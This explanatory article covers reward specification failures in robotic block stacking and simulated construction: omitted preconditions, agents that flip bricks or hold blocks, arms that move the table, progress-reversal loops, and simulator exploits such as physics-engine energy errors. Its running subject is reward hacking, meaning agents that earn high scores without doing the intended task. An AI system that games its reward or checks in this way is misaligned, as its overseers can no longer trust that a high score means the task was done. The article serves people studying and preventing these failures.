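# Reward specification failures in robotic construction: structures that slip, collapse or exploit the simulator

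## What a building robot must get right and how a reward can omit it

In a reward specification failure in robotic construction, a robot learns to build by maximising a numerical score, called the reward, and achieves a high score with a structure that slips, collapses or could stand only in a simulator. The structures are modest: towers of two or three bricks, small arches and bridges, and shelters over an object. The reward stands in for what the designers want, and these failures arise when it omits something the structure needs to stand or the robot needs to build it.

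Construction robots have traditionally followed a detailed plan, but this works poorly when small errors add up from block to block. *Learning to build covering structures with continuous adjustments* (Vallat, Kamgarpour and Parascho, 2026) and *Learning to Build* (Wang, Kirschner and colleagues, 2026) instead train a program to decide what to place next, one block at a time. Both papers study dry stacking, or building without glue or mortar, so only weight, contact and friction hold the structure together. Without a plan to follow, the program can learn about sound construction only from its rewards, the simulated physics, or the limits its designers put on its choices.

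### Learning from a reward

The method is reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. At each step an agent (the program in control) receives a state, such as the current arrangement of blocks, and takes an action, such as placing a block at a given position. A reward function then gives the agent a number for that state or action. The policy is the learned rule the agent uses to choose its next action, and an episode is one attempt at the task, from the starting position to success, failure or a time limit. The size of a step varies. In the work of Wang and colleagues, each action places one block, and separate software moves the arm. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) had a simulated arm stack one Lego brick on another. Each action set the speeds of the arm and finger joints for 50 milliseconds, and an episode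 lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds.

Training adjusts the policy to maximise the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with a discount that makes later rewards count for less:

V = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the first action, and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, which Wang and colleagues use, the reward for the first block counts in full and the reward for the fifth is multiplied by about 0.66. A property of the structure that affects none of these rewards, directly or indirectly, has no influence on V.

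The simplest reward for a building task is 1 for the finished structure and 0 for everything else. This reward is hard to misinterpret, but agents struggle to learn from it because an untrained agent moves more or less at random and almost never finishes anything. Popov and colleagues found that agents starting with both bricks on the table never learned to stack from this reward alone. They therefore added shaping rewards, which are given for intermediate progress. Agents received 0.125 for bringing the fingers around the first brick and 0.25 for lifting it, compared with 1 for the completed stack. Further terms rose smoothly as the hand neared the brick and the brick neared its destination. From the ordinary starting positions, agents learned to stack only with the full set of rewards.

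Wang and colleagues had the same problem when a structure had to reach a target point. Giving only +1 for touching the target slowed learning severely, so they added a reward that increases smoothly towards each target and subtracted a small constant for the area that each block covers. A block near the target then raises the total reward even if it doesn't reach the target, while a block far away lowers it. Other designers reward the structure's function. In *Structured agents for physical construction*, Bapst, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2019) gave simulated builders +1 for each target that a block touched or, in a sheltering task, a reward equal to the total length of the surfaces that the blocks covered from above.

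Popov and colleagues warn that reward shaping typically alters the solution to the optimisation problem, so the policy with the highest shaped reward may not be the one that best completes the task. Each extra term rewards something other than the finished structure, and the designer has to get that term right too.

### When a block tips and when it slides

A uniform block rests on a table with part of it over the edge. Its weight acts at its centre of mass, halfway along. The table can push the block up but cannot pull it down, and it can push only where the two touch. If the centre of mass lies beyond the edge, all the upward forces act on one side of it, so nothing cancels the turning effect of the weight and the block tips. A single block is therefore stable only if less than half its length overhangs. At exactly half, the forces still balance, but the stability margin, the distance that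 separates a structure from tipping or sliding, is zero. *Before the Tipping Point* (2026), a study of robots that push objects to locate their centres of mass, describes the corresponding state of a tilted object, in which the centre of mass is directly above the pivot and the slightest disturbance causes a fall.

The same principle applies to stacks, where it must hold at every level. Paterson and Zwick's *Overhang* (2007) describes the classical arrangement, in which the top block projects by 1/2 of a block length beyond the one below it, the next by 1/4, then 1/6, then 1/8. Four blocks reach 25/24 of a block length past the table, so the top one is entirely beyond the table's edge. Each group of upper blocks has its joint centre of mass exactly above the edge of its support, which again leaves no margin. Blocks can also serve as counterweights, which extend the reach much further. Wang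 and colleagues' policy learned on its own to use a counterweight to reach a target beyond an overhang.

A stack can topple even when each block would balance on the one beneath it. *ScaffoldM3C* (2026), a method for planning brick structures, treats a newly placed block as stable if its centre lies above the area spanned by its contacts with the blocks directly underneath. If this were the only check, a stack of three equal blocks, each shifted by 0.4 of a block length over the one below, would pass, because each shift is less than half a length. But the upper two blocks together have their centre of mass 0.6 of a length from the centre of the bottom block, beyond its edge, so they topple as a pair.

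Even a check of joint centres of mass can be wrong. Paterson and Zwick give the example of an inverted triangle with one block at the bottom, two above it and three on top. It is symmetrical, so its total weight acts over the middle of the bottom block, but it still collapses. The outer blocks of the top row tip the middle two outwards, and the central top block is too light to hold down their inner ends. A reliable test has to check whether some set of contact forces, which can push but not pull, could keep every block in equilibrium at once. For frictionless blocks, Paterson and Zwick reduce this to a system of linear equations and inequalities that a computer can solve quickly. Wang and colleagues judge their structures with a related method called rigid-block equilibrium, and *StableLego* (2024) uses it for Lego assemblies.

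A block stays put on a slope only if friction can hold it. Gravity pulls a block of mass m downhill with force mg sin θ, where θ is the angle of the slope, and presses it against the surface with force mg cos θ. Friction can resist a downhill force of up to μ times the pressing force, where μ is the coefficient of static friction. The mass cancels, so the block is on the point of sliding when tan θ = μ and slides on any steeper slope, as UCSB Physics' *Block sliding down incline* derives. The limit is about 8.5 degrees at μ = 0.15 and about 16.7 degrees at μ = 0.3. Teaching notes from San José State University give approximate ranges for μ of 0.15 to 0.60 for dry metal on metal, 0.25 to 0.50 for wood on wood and 0.40 to 0.70 for stone on stone. These ranges are wide enough that a designer who takes a plausible figure from a table can still be wrong by a factor of two.

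A sideways push can make an object slide or tip, depending on which threshold it reaches first. According to *Before the Tipping Point*, an object slides once the push exceeds the friction coefficient μ times the force pressing the object down, and tips once the push has enough leverage to overcome the object's weight. With μ = 0.3, a cube pushed horizontally at its top edge slides when the push reaches 0.3 of its weight, before the 0.5 needed to tip it. A block twice as tall as it is wide, pushed the same way, tips at 0.25 of its weight, before it can slide.

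### Every stage has to stand, and the hand has to get out

A drawing shows only the finished structure, but a robot must also keep each partly built version from collapsing. An arch, for example, cannot support itself until it is complete. Vallat and colleagues use two robots, one to place the next block while the other holds the free end. At each step, their simulation adds a block held by one robot, releases the previously held block, and tests whether the structure remains standing. They note that a poor choice may bring the structure down at once or, worse, leave it standing but certain to collapse several blocks later. *LMBuild* (2026), a benchmark for structures designed by language models, tests at each construction step whether the new part can reach its place without passing through existing parts, and whether the partly built structure is then supported and, if it has to stand freely,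 stable against tipping. Each stage's margin is that of its weakest subassembly, because one unsupported or unstable component is enough to compromise the stage.

The robot's movements add further conditions. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Backward Layout Search for Sequence-Constrained Robotic Assembly*, list the motions needed to place one part: pick it up, back away with it, carry it over, insert it, release it, back away from it and return to the starting position. A step is feasible only if a single grasp allows all of these motions without collision. Once released, the part itself becomes an obstacle to the gripper. *Physics-Aware Combinatorial Assembly Sequence Planning using Data-free Action Masking* (2024) notes that a suction gripper needs only the space above a block, whereas a gripper with two parallel jaws also needs space beside it. Pressing a Lego brick into place also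 loads the structure below, which may then need extra support.

### Omitted preconditions

An omitted precondition is something the structure or action needs in order to succeed but that the reward neither tests nor implies. Suppose a robot has to set one 5-centimetre block on another. Its reward at each step is the height in centimetres of the upper block's underside. The block scores 5 per step whether it is correctly stacked or the robot is holding it in the air at that height, and it scores 30 if the robot holds it at 30 centimetres. Opening the gripper can only lower the score, so training will tend to produce a robot that lifts the block and never lets go. Capping the reward at 5 removes the incentive to lift the block higher, but holding it still scores as much as stacking it and is easier to learn. The reward also needs to require release, which it would do if the height were measured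 only after the gripper had opened and withdrawn.

Some conditions need no reward term of their own because another term implies them. Popov and colleagues reward the agent when the brick is at least 3 centimetres above the table, without measuring the grip, because they reason that the brick can only be there if the arm is holding it. This works as long as the agent can't produce the same measurement another way. The standard example of a way the designers had not foreseen is an agent flipping a brick over to raise its underside.

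Designers can encode a condition as a penalty, a termination, a gate or a filter, so when a condition is missing from the reward, something else may enforce it. The reward that Wang and colleagues use does not include stability. Before the policy chooses, a filter removes every placement that would overlap something or that the equilibrium test classifies as unstable, so the omission does no harm if the test is right. However, neither the reward nor the filter accounted for the space the gripper needs, and in one physical task the robot could not place the fifth block without a collision.

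In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term, also known as reward hacking, as behaviour that satisfies the stated objective without achieving the intended outcome. The robot that holds its block in the air is a clear case. Many building failures involve no loophole. A policy may leave no margin because nothing in the reward favours one.

### Three causes of the same collapse

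A structure can fail for three reasons, and the rubble often looks the same in each case. The reward may have omitted a condition the structure had to meet. The physics used in training or checking may have differed from those of the real structure (a model error). Or the robot may have carried out a sound plan badly, by misplacing a block or catching it with the gripper (an execution error).

Suppose a policy plans to leave a block overhanging by 0.48 of its length, and the plan passes an equilibrium test. If the robot places the block 0.03 of a length too far out, the overhang becomes 0.51 and the block falls. Errors of that size are ordinary, since Wang and colleagues measured average placement offsets of 0.01 to 0.04 of a block across their physical tasks, with a maximum of 0.09. An engineer could reasonably blame the placement, the checker or the reward. The checker assumed perfect placement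 and didn't report how close the structure was to falling. The reward was the same for an overhang of 0.48 as for a safer design that reached the same target. Fixing any of the three might have prevented the fall.

Measurements can help identify why a structure fell. If the planned structure falls in the training simulator and still scores well, the reward is at fault. If it stands there as planned but falls when simulated with the real blocks' measured positions, the physics model is probably adequate and the problem is the placement, or a plan with tolerances too tight for any real robot. If the simulated structure stands even at the measured positions while the real one falls, the physics model may be wrong, though an unrecorded knock could also explain the collapse. In *RecastVLA* (2026), a real robot's stack collapsed during repeated attempts to build it higher, and the notes on the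 run list instability and contact with the arm as characteristic causes.

Slipping can likewise result from the reward, the friction estimate or the gripper's motion. If the reward is given the instant a block touches its target, a policy can earn it for a block that then slides off, even if the simulated friction is perfect. Bapst and colleagues guard against this by running the physics forward after each placement until all blocks have come to rest. A joint sloping at 12 degrees holds at a friction coefficient of μ = 0.3 but slides at 0.15, so a policy trained on the higher figure will build joints that fail on smoother blocks. A gripper can also make a block slip by dragging it sideways while withdrawing, even if the reward and the friction estimate are good.

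Simulator exploits are high-scoring behaviours that work only because simulated physics differs from real physics. They therefore require a model error, along with a reward that depends only on the result, however the agent achieved it. Clumsy execution is not a cause, since the behaviour succeeds in the simulator where the agent learned it. Relying on an idealisation that the designers chose openly is less serious. In the tasks of Bapst and colleagues, an agent may make a block sticky, so that it bonds unbreakably with whatever it touches. An agent that relies on sticky blocks is following the task's rules, but, as Wang and colleagues observe, the resulting behaviour does not carry over to dry stacking.

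Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment as part of the task specification. By their definition, a simulated walker that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground had a misspecified task, because its designers had made incorrect assumptions about the simulator's physics. This definition is reasonable for discussing the designers' responsibility, but it treats model errors as specification errors. Keeping the two separate is more useful to someone who has to fix a building robot, because a better reward will not correct a friction coefficient that is twice the real one.

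## Failures reported from simulated block stacking

Researchers usually mention a faulty reward only briefly, in a paper about the method that eventually worked. The best-known example is in the Lego study by Popov and colleagues, who describe three unexpected behaviours in one sentence and show them in a video. They also give the full reward function, so a reader can work out why an agent might have behaved this way.

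### The Lego study

The simulation closely matched a real Jaco arm in the researchers' laboratory, with six joints in the arm and three in the fingers. Each episode of the full task began with two Duplo bricks on the table. In the final version of the reward, the amount the agent received at each step depended on how far it had got:

| Situation at this step | Reward for the step |
|---|---|
| First brick in place on the second | 1 |
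| First brick more than 3 cm above the table, but not in place | 0.25, rising to 0.5 as the brick nears its destination |
| Fingers around the first brick, which is still on the table | 0.125 |
| None of these | 0, rising to 0.125 as the hand nears the brick |

Only one row applies at a time, so an agent that has stacked the bricks gets 1 per step and nothing for grasping. Popov and colleagues report that policies averaging more than 100 per episode reliably stack the bricks. An agent that only holds the brick close to its destination can't reach that total, because it collects at most 150 × 0.5 = 75 over the 150 steps of an episode.

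The two main tests check less than their names suggest. The grasp test checks only the brick's height. The stacking test checks whether a point near the centre of the first brick is inside a small box around where it would be if the bricks were stacked. It doesn't check that the brick is the right way up or that the fingers have let go. The paper reports no agent that exploited the stacking test, but the grasp test did go wrong while the researchers were designing the reward.

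Some agents flipped the brick over instead of picking it up. Popov and colleagues attributed this to a grasping reward calculated from the wrong reference point on the brick. The reward relied on the assumption that a raised brick must be in the arm's grip. But if the reference point is on the underside, turning the brick upside down raises that point by the height of the brick without a grip. Measuring from the centre would probably have prevented this, since the centre stays at about the same height when a brick turns over.

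Other agents grasped the brick in a way that was unsuitable for stacking. The paper doesn't describe these grips, but the agents may have wrapped their fingers under the brick or held it at a steep tilt. Any grip that lifts the brick earns the 0.25. The term that then guides the brick to its destination measures the distance between two points, so a tilted brick can score as well as a level one. Only the stacking reward depends on a suitable grip, and an agent with a bad grip never receives it, so the agent gets no signal that the grip was the problem. A suitable grip is therefore an omitted precondition of the grasping reward, even though the full reward implies it.

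### Why an agent might keep holding the brick

In the remaining failure, the agent held the brick but did not stack it. Popov and colleagues explain that the agent would have lost the grasping reward before it began to receive the stacking reward. The grasp test depends only on height, so this can happen if the brick drops below the height threshold before it enters the box that counts as stacked.

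An agent can earn more reward by holding a brick than by trying to stack it. Suppose the agent is holding the brick with 100 steps left. Holding it earns 0.25 per step, or 25 in total. An attempt to stack takes 10 steps, during which the agent earns nothing, and succeeds with probability p. Success earns 1 for each of the remaining 90 steps, so the attempt earns 90p on average. Holding is better when 90p is less than 25, or when p is below about 0.28. If the agent can earn 0.5 per step by hovering near the stacking site with the brick, holding earns 50 and the threshold doubles to about 0.56.

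This calculation assumes that a failed attempt earns nothing for the rest of the episode and that later rewards count in full. Neither assumption is quite right. An agent that drops the brick may be able to pick it up again. If that takes 20 steps, it can still hold the brick for the last 70 and earn 17.5, which lowers the threshold from 0.28 to about 0.10. The agents in the study also discounted future rewards, which raises the threshold because the steps without reward come before the reward for stacking. At a discount factor of 0.95, chosen here for illustration, the threshold rises from 0.28 to 0.42. When only 13 steps are left, holding the brick earns 3.25, more than the 3 earned by even a certain success.

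An agent that stacks reliably earns a total reward of 90, compared with 25 for one that holds, so the highest-scoring policy is to stack, as the designers wanted. But a beginner succeeds far less often than 28 per cent of the time, so its early attempts lower its score, and it learns to stop trying before it has practised enough to make trying worthwhile. A better learning algorithm might get past this point without a change to the reward. The flipped brick is a similar case, since flipping earns 0.25 and stacking earns 1.

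The learning curves in the study fit this account. Agents rewarded only for grasping and stacking learned to grasp slowly. Adding a reward for reaching the brick made them learn to grasp much sooner, but they then made no further progress. The full reward succeeded where these simpler ones failed, even though it also gives up to 0.5 for hovering. The hovering term draws the brick towards its destination, where a small movement may be enough to complete the stack. It increases the reward for holding the brick, but it also makes success more likely and shortens the gap without reward. It is hard to predict from the formula which effect will be stronger, but in this experiment it was the second.

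### The flipped brick retold

Krakovna and colleagues opened their 2020 article with the flipped brick, and many readers know the case only from that article. According to the article, the designers rewarded the agent for the height of the brick's bottom face when the agent was not touching the brick. The agent turned the brick over because that was easier than stacking it.

This account differs from the original in ways that affect the lesson. A reader asked why the robot hadn't put the upside-down brick on top of the other one, which would have raised its bottom face even further. One of the article's authors replied that the reward was a fixed amount, given once the bottom face was more than 3 centimetres up, rather than proportional to height. A flipped brick therefore already earned everything the grasping term could give, whereas with a proportional reward the agent could have kept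 improving its score by raising the brick further. The published formula also omits the condition about not touching the brick.

The retelling also makes it look as if the designers defined success by the height of the bottom face. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a fuller definition, in which the brick's top face must be above its bottom face and the bottom face must line up with the top of the other brick. In the original study, height was a test for an intermediate step, and stacking had its own test and a reward four times as large. Requiring the brick to be the right way up would still improve the published stacking test, which compares only positions.

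Both groups of researchers warn that shaping can change which policy is best, though Krakovna and colleagues exempt potential-based shaping. The Lego study illustrates this danger only weakly, because stacking would still have earned the most reward. The agents instead learned an easier behaviour that earned less.

Neither version shows how common flipping was. Popov and colleagues trained 10 agents for each experimental condition, but they don't report how many flipped the brick or whether those agents would have stopped with more training. A single video proves that a reward can produce a behaviour, but estimating how often it does so requires a count of all the training runs, including those in which nothing odd happened. Collecting more anecdotes doesn't solve this, because researchers tend to report only the surprising failures and may miss any failure that their own test counts as a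 success.

### Starting closer to the goal

Popov and colleagues also changed where the agent started. In one experiment, some episodes began as usual and others with the brick already in the gripper. Agents rewarded only for the finished stack still learned nothing, but every shaped reward worked better than before. Even with rewards only for grasping and stacking, some agents now learned the whole task. This fits the arithmetic above, since an agent that often starts with the brick in its gripper gets a lot of practice at the step it would otherwise avoid.

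In another experiment, a controller that could already do the task ran for a random number of steps before the learning agent took over, so the agent started anywhere from near the beginning of the task to near its end. With these starting points, rewarding only a finished stack was enough for all the agents to learn to stack within a million steps, or less than an hour on 16 simulated robots. There was no reward for grasping, so they could gain nothing by flipping the brick or holding on to it.

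The method requires someone to supply the controller. Popov and colleagues suggest a human demonstrator or a previously trained agent, but that agent may itself have needed a shaped reward, so the work of reward design may have moved to an earlier stage. The final policies were reliable in simulation, stacking the bricks in 95.5 per cent of 1,000 trials from random starting positions, and in 98.2 per cent when the brick began in the gripper. The paper doesn't specify which combination of reward and starting states produced these policies.

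### Moving the table

A simple reward for success can also go wrong. In 2018, a user of OpenAI's simulated robotics tasks reported that an arm trained to push a block to a target had learned to move the table instead. A public catalogue of specification gaming later included the report.

OpenAI's *Ingredients for robotics research* gives the default reward in these tasks as −1 at each step until the goal is reached, within some tolerance, and 0 afterwards. OpenAI recommends this reward over a denser one as more realistic for robotics. The Farama Foundation's documentation defines the goal of the pushing task as three coordinates for the block's final position, always on top of the table. The reward depends only on the block's coordinates, which also change if the table slides with the block on it, though the designers evidently pictured the table staying still.

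The training method may have made the discovery easier. The user had trained the arm with hindsight experience replay, which learns from failed attempts by treating the block's final position as if it had been the target. If the arm accidentally bumps the table and shifts the block, the technique can count that attempt as a successful example of moving the block to its new position.

Moving the table also exploits the simulator if the real table is bolted to the floor, because the trick then relies on a model error and will fail outside the simulator. If the real table is light and stands on a smooth floor, the arm might well push it too. The reward is at fault in both cases because it doesn't require the table to stay still. A designer could add that requirement or measure the block's position relative to the table, but with the relative measure alone, the arm might still slide the table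 under a block it was holding in place.

### Towers that depend on the hand

In *Towards Practical Multi-Object Manipulation using Relational Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Jabri and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated robot arm to build towers of up to six cubes, each 5 centimetres wide. At every step, the robot earned a reward of 1 for each block within 5 centimetres of its target position. It learned to hold the top two blocks in its gripper at the right height instead of placing them and moving its hand away.

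A tower with its top two blocks in the gripper earns the full reward, the same as one that stands by itself, and letting go only adds the risk that something will fall. More training would not have helped, because no other policy could score higher. The fault is therefore more serious than the one in the Lego study, where the agents could still earn more reward by stacking. The usual measure of success would not have revealed it either. Li and colleagues count an episode as successful if every block is within its goal position at the last step, and a tower held by the gripper meets that condition.

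The tolerance is also very loose. A 5-centimetre cube resting on another tips over once its centre is more than 2.5 centimetres off to one side. A block that is 4 centimetres off can stay in place only while something else supports it, yet it still passes the reward's position test. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that the block has been released or is balanced.

To discourage the holding, Li and colleagues added a term intended to make the robot move its hand away from a finished tower. They describe it as a penalty that applies when the hand is more than 10 centimetres from a complete tower, which would punish that movement. Presumably the sign or the condition is misstated in the text, since the trained robot stacked six blocks in 75 per cent of trials. They do not compare agents trained with and without the term, so its contribution to that figure is unknown.

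In some of the remaining failures, the robot knocked blocks off the table while building. In others, it completed the tower, which then toppled, and the robot either lost a block over the edge or ran out of time to rebuild. A collapse reduces the reward because fallen blocks no longer add to it, so the reward favours stability to some extent. But the discount factor was 0.98, so a loss 100 steps later counts for only about 13 per cent as much as an immediate one. A topple near the end of an episode also loses little reward because few steps remain. Either effect could have given the robot too little incentive to build carefully, although clumsy movements might equally explain the collapses.

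In some cases the arm moved back and forth without making progress, often when the next block lay very close to the base of the tower. Li and colleagues hypothesize that picking up this block risked toppling the tower and that the agent oscillated to reduce the risk. This is plausible because the blocks already in place earn reward at every step, but the agent may just as well have had too little experience with blocks in that position. One test would be to put the block in the same place beside a tower that the simulator holds rigid. If the arm then picked it up without oscillating, the risk of collapse would be the more likely explanation.

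### When adding a block is too risky

Earlier work provides better evidence for this kind of caution. In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) trained a similar arm to stack up to six blocks, using 100 human demonstrations recorded in virtual reality. For the taller towers, the agent's reward at each step was the number of blocks within 5 centimetres of their targets, minus 1 because the bottom block started in place.

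The researchers also removed the part of training that directly imitated the demonstrations. On the four-block task, the agent then learned to add just one block to the first and never completed a tower. Nair and colleagues explain that building higher could lower the reward if the agent knocked over a block already in place, so it learned to pause after earning a certain amount of reward. They describe this as a local optimum, meaning a behaviour better than anything close to it but worse than the best available.

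Under this reward formula, the agent risks more as the tower grows. Suppose k blocks are in place, counting the bottom one, and a failed attempt knocks down all the others for the rest of the episode. Pausing earns k − 1 per step, adding a block successfully earns k, and a collapse earns 0. Ignoring discounting, an attempt raises the expected reward only if its chance of success is greater than (k − 1)/k. The agent must succeed more than half the time to justify a third block, and more than 80 per cent of the time to justify a sixth. From the fourth block on, the threshold is higher than either of those in the Lego example, because the agent has more to lose.

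As in the Lego study, changing the starting states helped with the hardest version of the task. When some episodes began partway through a demonstration, success at stacking six blocks rose from 4 to 32 per cent. Nair and colleagues attribute the improvement to the agent regularly receiving higher rewards. With four blocks, however, the same change lowered success from 91 to 73 per cent. Each method was trained only once with six blocks and twice with four, so the size of either effect is uncertain.

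Success in this study, as in the later one by Li and colleagues, meant only that all the blocks were near their targets at the end. A robot could have met this standard while holding part of the tower, but Nair and colleagues report no such behaviour. The demonstrations may have prevented it, because the people who recorded them let go of their blocks. The researchers discarded more than half of the recordings because the demonstrator had knocked over the tower while letting go. An agent that imitates the rest will tend to release its blocks cleanly, even though the reward doesn't require it. Li and colleagues trained their agent without demonstrations, which could be why it found the loophole.

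### Undoing the work to repeat it

Rewarding each successful action can also fail if the reward doesn't depend on whether the structure is getting closer to completion. In *Good Robot!*, Hundt, Killeen and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated robot to build stacks and rows of four cubes. From an overhead view, the agent chose whether to push, grasp or place, and where, while conventional software moved the arm. The simplest reward gave 1 for a successful grasp or placement and 0.1 for a successful push.

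In one training run, the robot kept picking up the same object and putting it back in the same spot. Its grasps succeeded 99 per cent of the time, but it did not complete a single stack or row. The reward explains this behaviour if the spot was the top of a stack. Removing the block earns 1 for the grasp, and putting it back earns 1 for the placement because the stack has grown taller again. Building a stack of four takes three grasps and three placements and earns 6, which is the same reward per action. The loop can also continue indefinitely, whereas finishing the stack ends the trial. The reward doesn't discourage carelessness either, since a grasp that secures one block but knocks over the rest of the stack still earns the full amount.

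Hundt and colleagues call this kind of setback progress reversal. They addressed it by measuring progress as the height of the stack, or the length of the row, relative to the goal. Any action that reduced progress now earned no reward, and during training the researchers reset the scene after such an action. The share of completed trials rose from at most 13 per cent with the original reward to 94 per cent. The number of actions per trial fell from more than 200 to about 22.

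The reset probably matters as much as withholding the reward for the grasp. Without the reset, a robot could keep taking the top block off a stack and putting it back indefinitely, earning nothing for each grasp but 1 for each placement, half the previous reward per cycle. The reset removes the partly built stack, so the robot has to start again. Because the researchers introduced both changes together, the improvement from 13 to 94 per cent measures their combined effect.

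The loop appeared in one of only two runs, so this study, like the Lego paper, does not establish how often it occurs. The comparison between rewards is more informative because it covers 100 test trials for each trained model. A later version of the reward function also scaled each reward by the progress made so far. With this version and a filter that ruled out actions certain to fail, the robot completed 99 per cent of trials. When Hundt and colleagues changed only the reward for a push, raising it from 0.1 to 1 to match the reward for a grasp or a placement, the robot completed 27 per cent.

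## Builders and designs that exploited the simulator

Simulator exploits depend on errors in the simulated physics. These errors often arise where objects touch, so they are a particular problem for dry stacking. By contrast, the robot that held up the top of its tower and the one that flipped its brick would have scored just as well in a perfect simulation.

### How a physics engine can create energy

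A physics engine, the program that calculates how simulated objects move, advances in short steps. At each step it calculates the forces on every object, updates the velocities and positions, and checks which objects are touching. It calculates nothing between steps. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) audited robot benchmarks that use steps of 2 or 4 milliseconds. A block falling at 2 metres per second moves 8 millimetres in a 4-millisecond step, so it can be up to 8 millimetres inside the table before the engine registers a contact.

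The engine then pushes the block out of the table. A real surface slows an object that presses into it and gives back at most the energy it absorbed, but the simulated block entered the table without slowing down. If the push grows with the depth of the overlap, the block can leave faster than it arrived because the push adds energy to the simulation.

The size of the error depends on the engine and its settings. PhysX separates overlapping objects within a single step, up to a maximum speed the user can set, while MuJoCo spreads the correction over several steps. Zhou and colleagues placed a simulated can at 300 positions inside a thin-walled basket, all close to a position from which the can had shot out during a test. In PhysX with the benchmark's settings, the can shot out from 91 per cent of these positions. In MuJoCo, it shot out from 5 per cent, or 42 per cent when the researchers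 made the engine correct overlaps faster. When they limited PhysX's separation speed to 0.1 metres per second, the can stayed in the basket every time.

In the benchmark episodes, a fixed threshold in PhysX's distance calculation caused it to mishandle small pieces of the basket's wall and report false overlaps. It typically reported an overlap of 21.5 millimetres between shapes that were about 15 millimetres apart. Removing 21.5 millimetres in one 4-millisecond step takes a speed of 5.4 metres per second. In one episode, a 10-gram can drifting at 0.2 metres per second accelerated to 22 metres per second without the robot touching it. It gained 2.4 joules, enough to send it about 25 metres straight up.

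Energy can also come from the way the engine calculates motion. The simplest procedure, the Euler method, finds the next position from the current velocity and the next velocity from the current force, as though neither changed during the step. For a mass on a spring, with a step of length h, this gives

x′ = x + hv and v′ = v − hω²x

where x is the position, v is the velocity and ω is 2π times the number of oscillations per second. The energy is proportional to v² + ω²x², and substituting the new values shows that each step multiplies it by 1 + h²ω². A real spring without friction would keep its energy constant. With a step of 1 millisecond, a part that swings once per second gains about 4 per cent in energy each second, which a little simulated friction would hide. A part that twitches ten times per second has its energy multiplied by about 50.

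A physics engine can also hold together objects that would separate in reality. It may give surfaces too much friction or joints too much strength, or, in the extreme case, make a bond unbreakable, as with the sticky blocks. On one benchmark, Zhou and colleagues flagged 3.7 per cent of 4,800 episodes because an object kept moving with the gripper after the gripper had opened. In half of the 20 flagged clips they checked by eye, the object had stuck to the open gripper or passed through it. A building reward that tests for release only by checking that the gripper is open would accept a block still hanging from one finger.

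Such faults can lower an agent's score as well as raise it. On five tasks that involved baskets or stacked bowls, 40 of one policy's 44 failures included a sudden movement that neither gravity nor the robot's touch could explain. So did 19 of its successes, mostly in a task where the can, once ejected, might land back in the basket. When the researchers replayed those 19 episodes with the separation speed limited, 10 failed. Nothing suggests that the policy had learned to exploit these movements, but an agent trained to maximise success in the same simulator could learn to do so.

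### Tall bodies that fell over

The best-documented exploits come from digital evolution, in which a program scores many candidate designs, keeps the best and varies them to produce the next generation. The scoring rule, or fitness function, serves as the reward. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) selected 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions by researchers in the field, so the collection shows what can happen but not how often.

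In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, varying their bodies and control systems together. He hoped they would learn to walk, and scored each one by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures instead grew tall and rigid and fell over, and some somersaulted to travel further. A pole that topples about its foot moves its centre sideways by half its height, so its score rises in proportion to its height. A 10-metre pole averages 0.5 metres per second over the ten seconds without moving a joint.

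To stop tall creatures from earning reward by falling over, Sims let each creature settle before he began to measure its speed. A tall body then fell before scoring started, so the energy it had at the start no longer raised its score.

Peter Krcah later bred similar creatures to jump. He first rewarded the greatest height reached by a creature's centre of gravity. Some runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres. Others produced tall towers that stood still, since a tower's centre of gravity is already high. Krcah then rewarded the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground, which a motionless tower could not raise.

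Some of the new creatures were extremely tall and scored almost ten times as well as before. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. It kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the measured block in its foot high into the air. This trick is similar to flipping the Lego brick.

All these creatures obeyed the simulated laws of motion, and similar bodies could fall in the same way in a laboratory. A more accurate engine would not have changed their scores much, so the fault was in the fitness function.

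### Bodies that ran on errors

Sims's other creatures exploited faults in the simulator itself. When he evolved swimmers, the simulator used a simple Euler method, which worked well at ordinary speeds. Some creatures twitched small body parts very quickly, and the accumulated errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. When he evolved jumpers, some triggered a fault in the collision code by striking two corners of their own bodies together in a certain way, which threw them into the air. Sims corrected the simulator, and the creatures then evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

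Nick Cheney and colleagues found a subtler exploit in soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator estimated the time step each body needed and used longer steps for bodies with fewer cells. Evolution produced bodies of only a few cells. With the longer steps, the lowest cells sank into the ground before the engine detected the collision and pushed them back up. The energy this added made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. The researchers kept the same reward and fixed the problem by increasing damping on contact with the ground, raising the minimum body size, and changing how the simulator calculated the time step.

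A simulator can also record a destructive force as zero. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop an aircraft landing on a carrier, and the score favoured low stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Evolution quickly produced solutions with nearly perfect scores. They generated forces too large for the computer to store, which sometimes overflowed to zero, and the scoring rule treated zero as a very gentle landing. A structural check with the same fault could give the most overloaded joint the best score.

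### Shelters and ramps in hide-and-seek

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment is the closest of these cases to construction. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of simulated agents in an arena with movable boxes and ramps. At each step the hiders received +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Neither team scored during the first 40 per cent of each episode, when the seekers could not move and the hiders could prepare.

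The hiders received no reward for building, but after about 25 million episodes they were pushing boxes together into shelters and locking them in place. About 75 million episodes later, the seekers learned to climb in using ramps, and the hiders soon responded by locking the ramps at the edge of the arena. A locked box stays where it is whatever its weight or friction, so these shelters provide little evidence about dry stacking. However, the researchers chose that rule openly, and hiders that used it were not exploiting an error.

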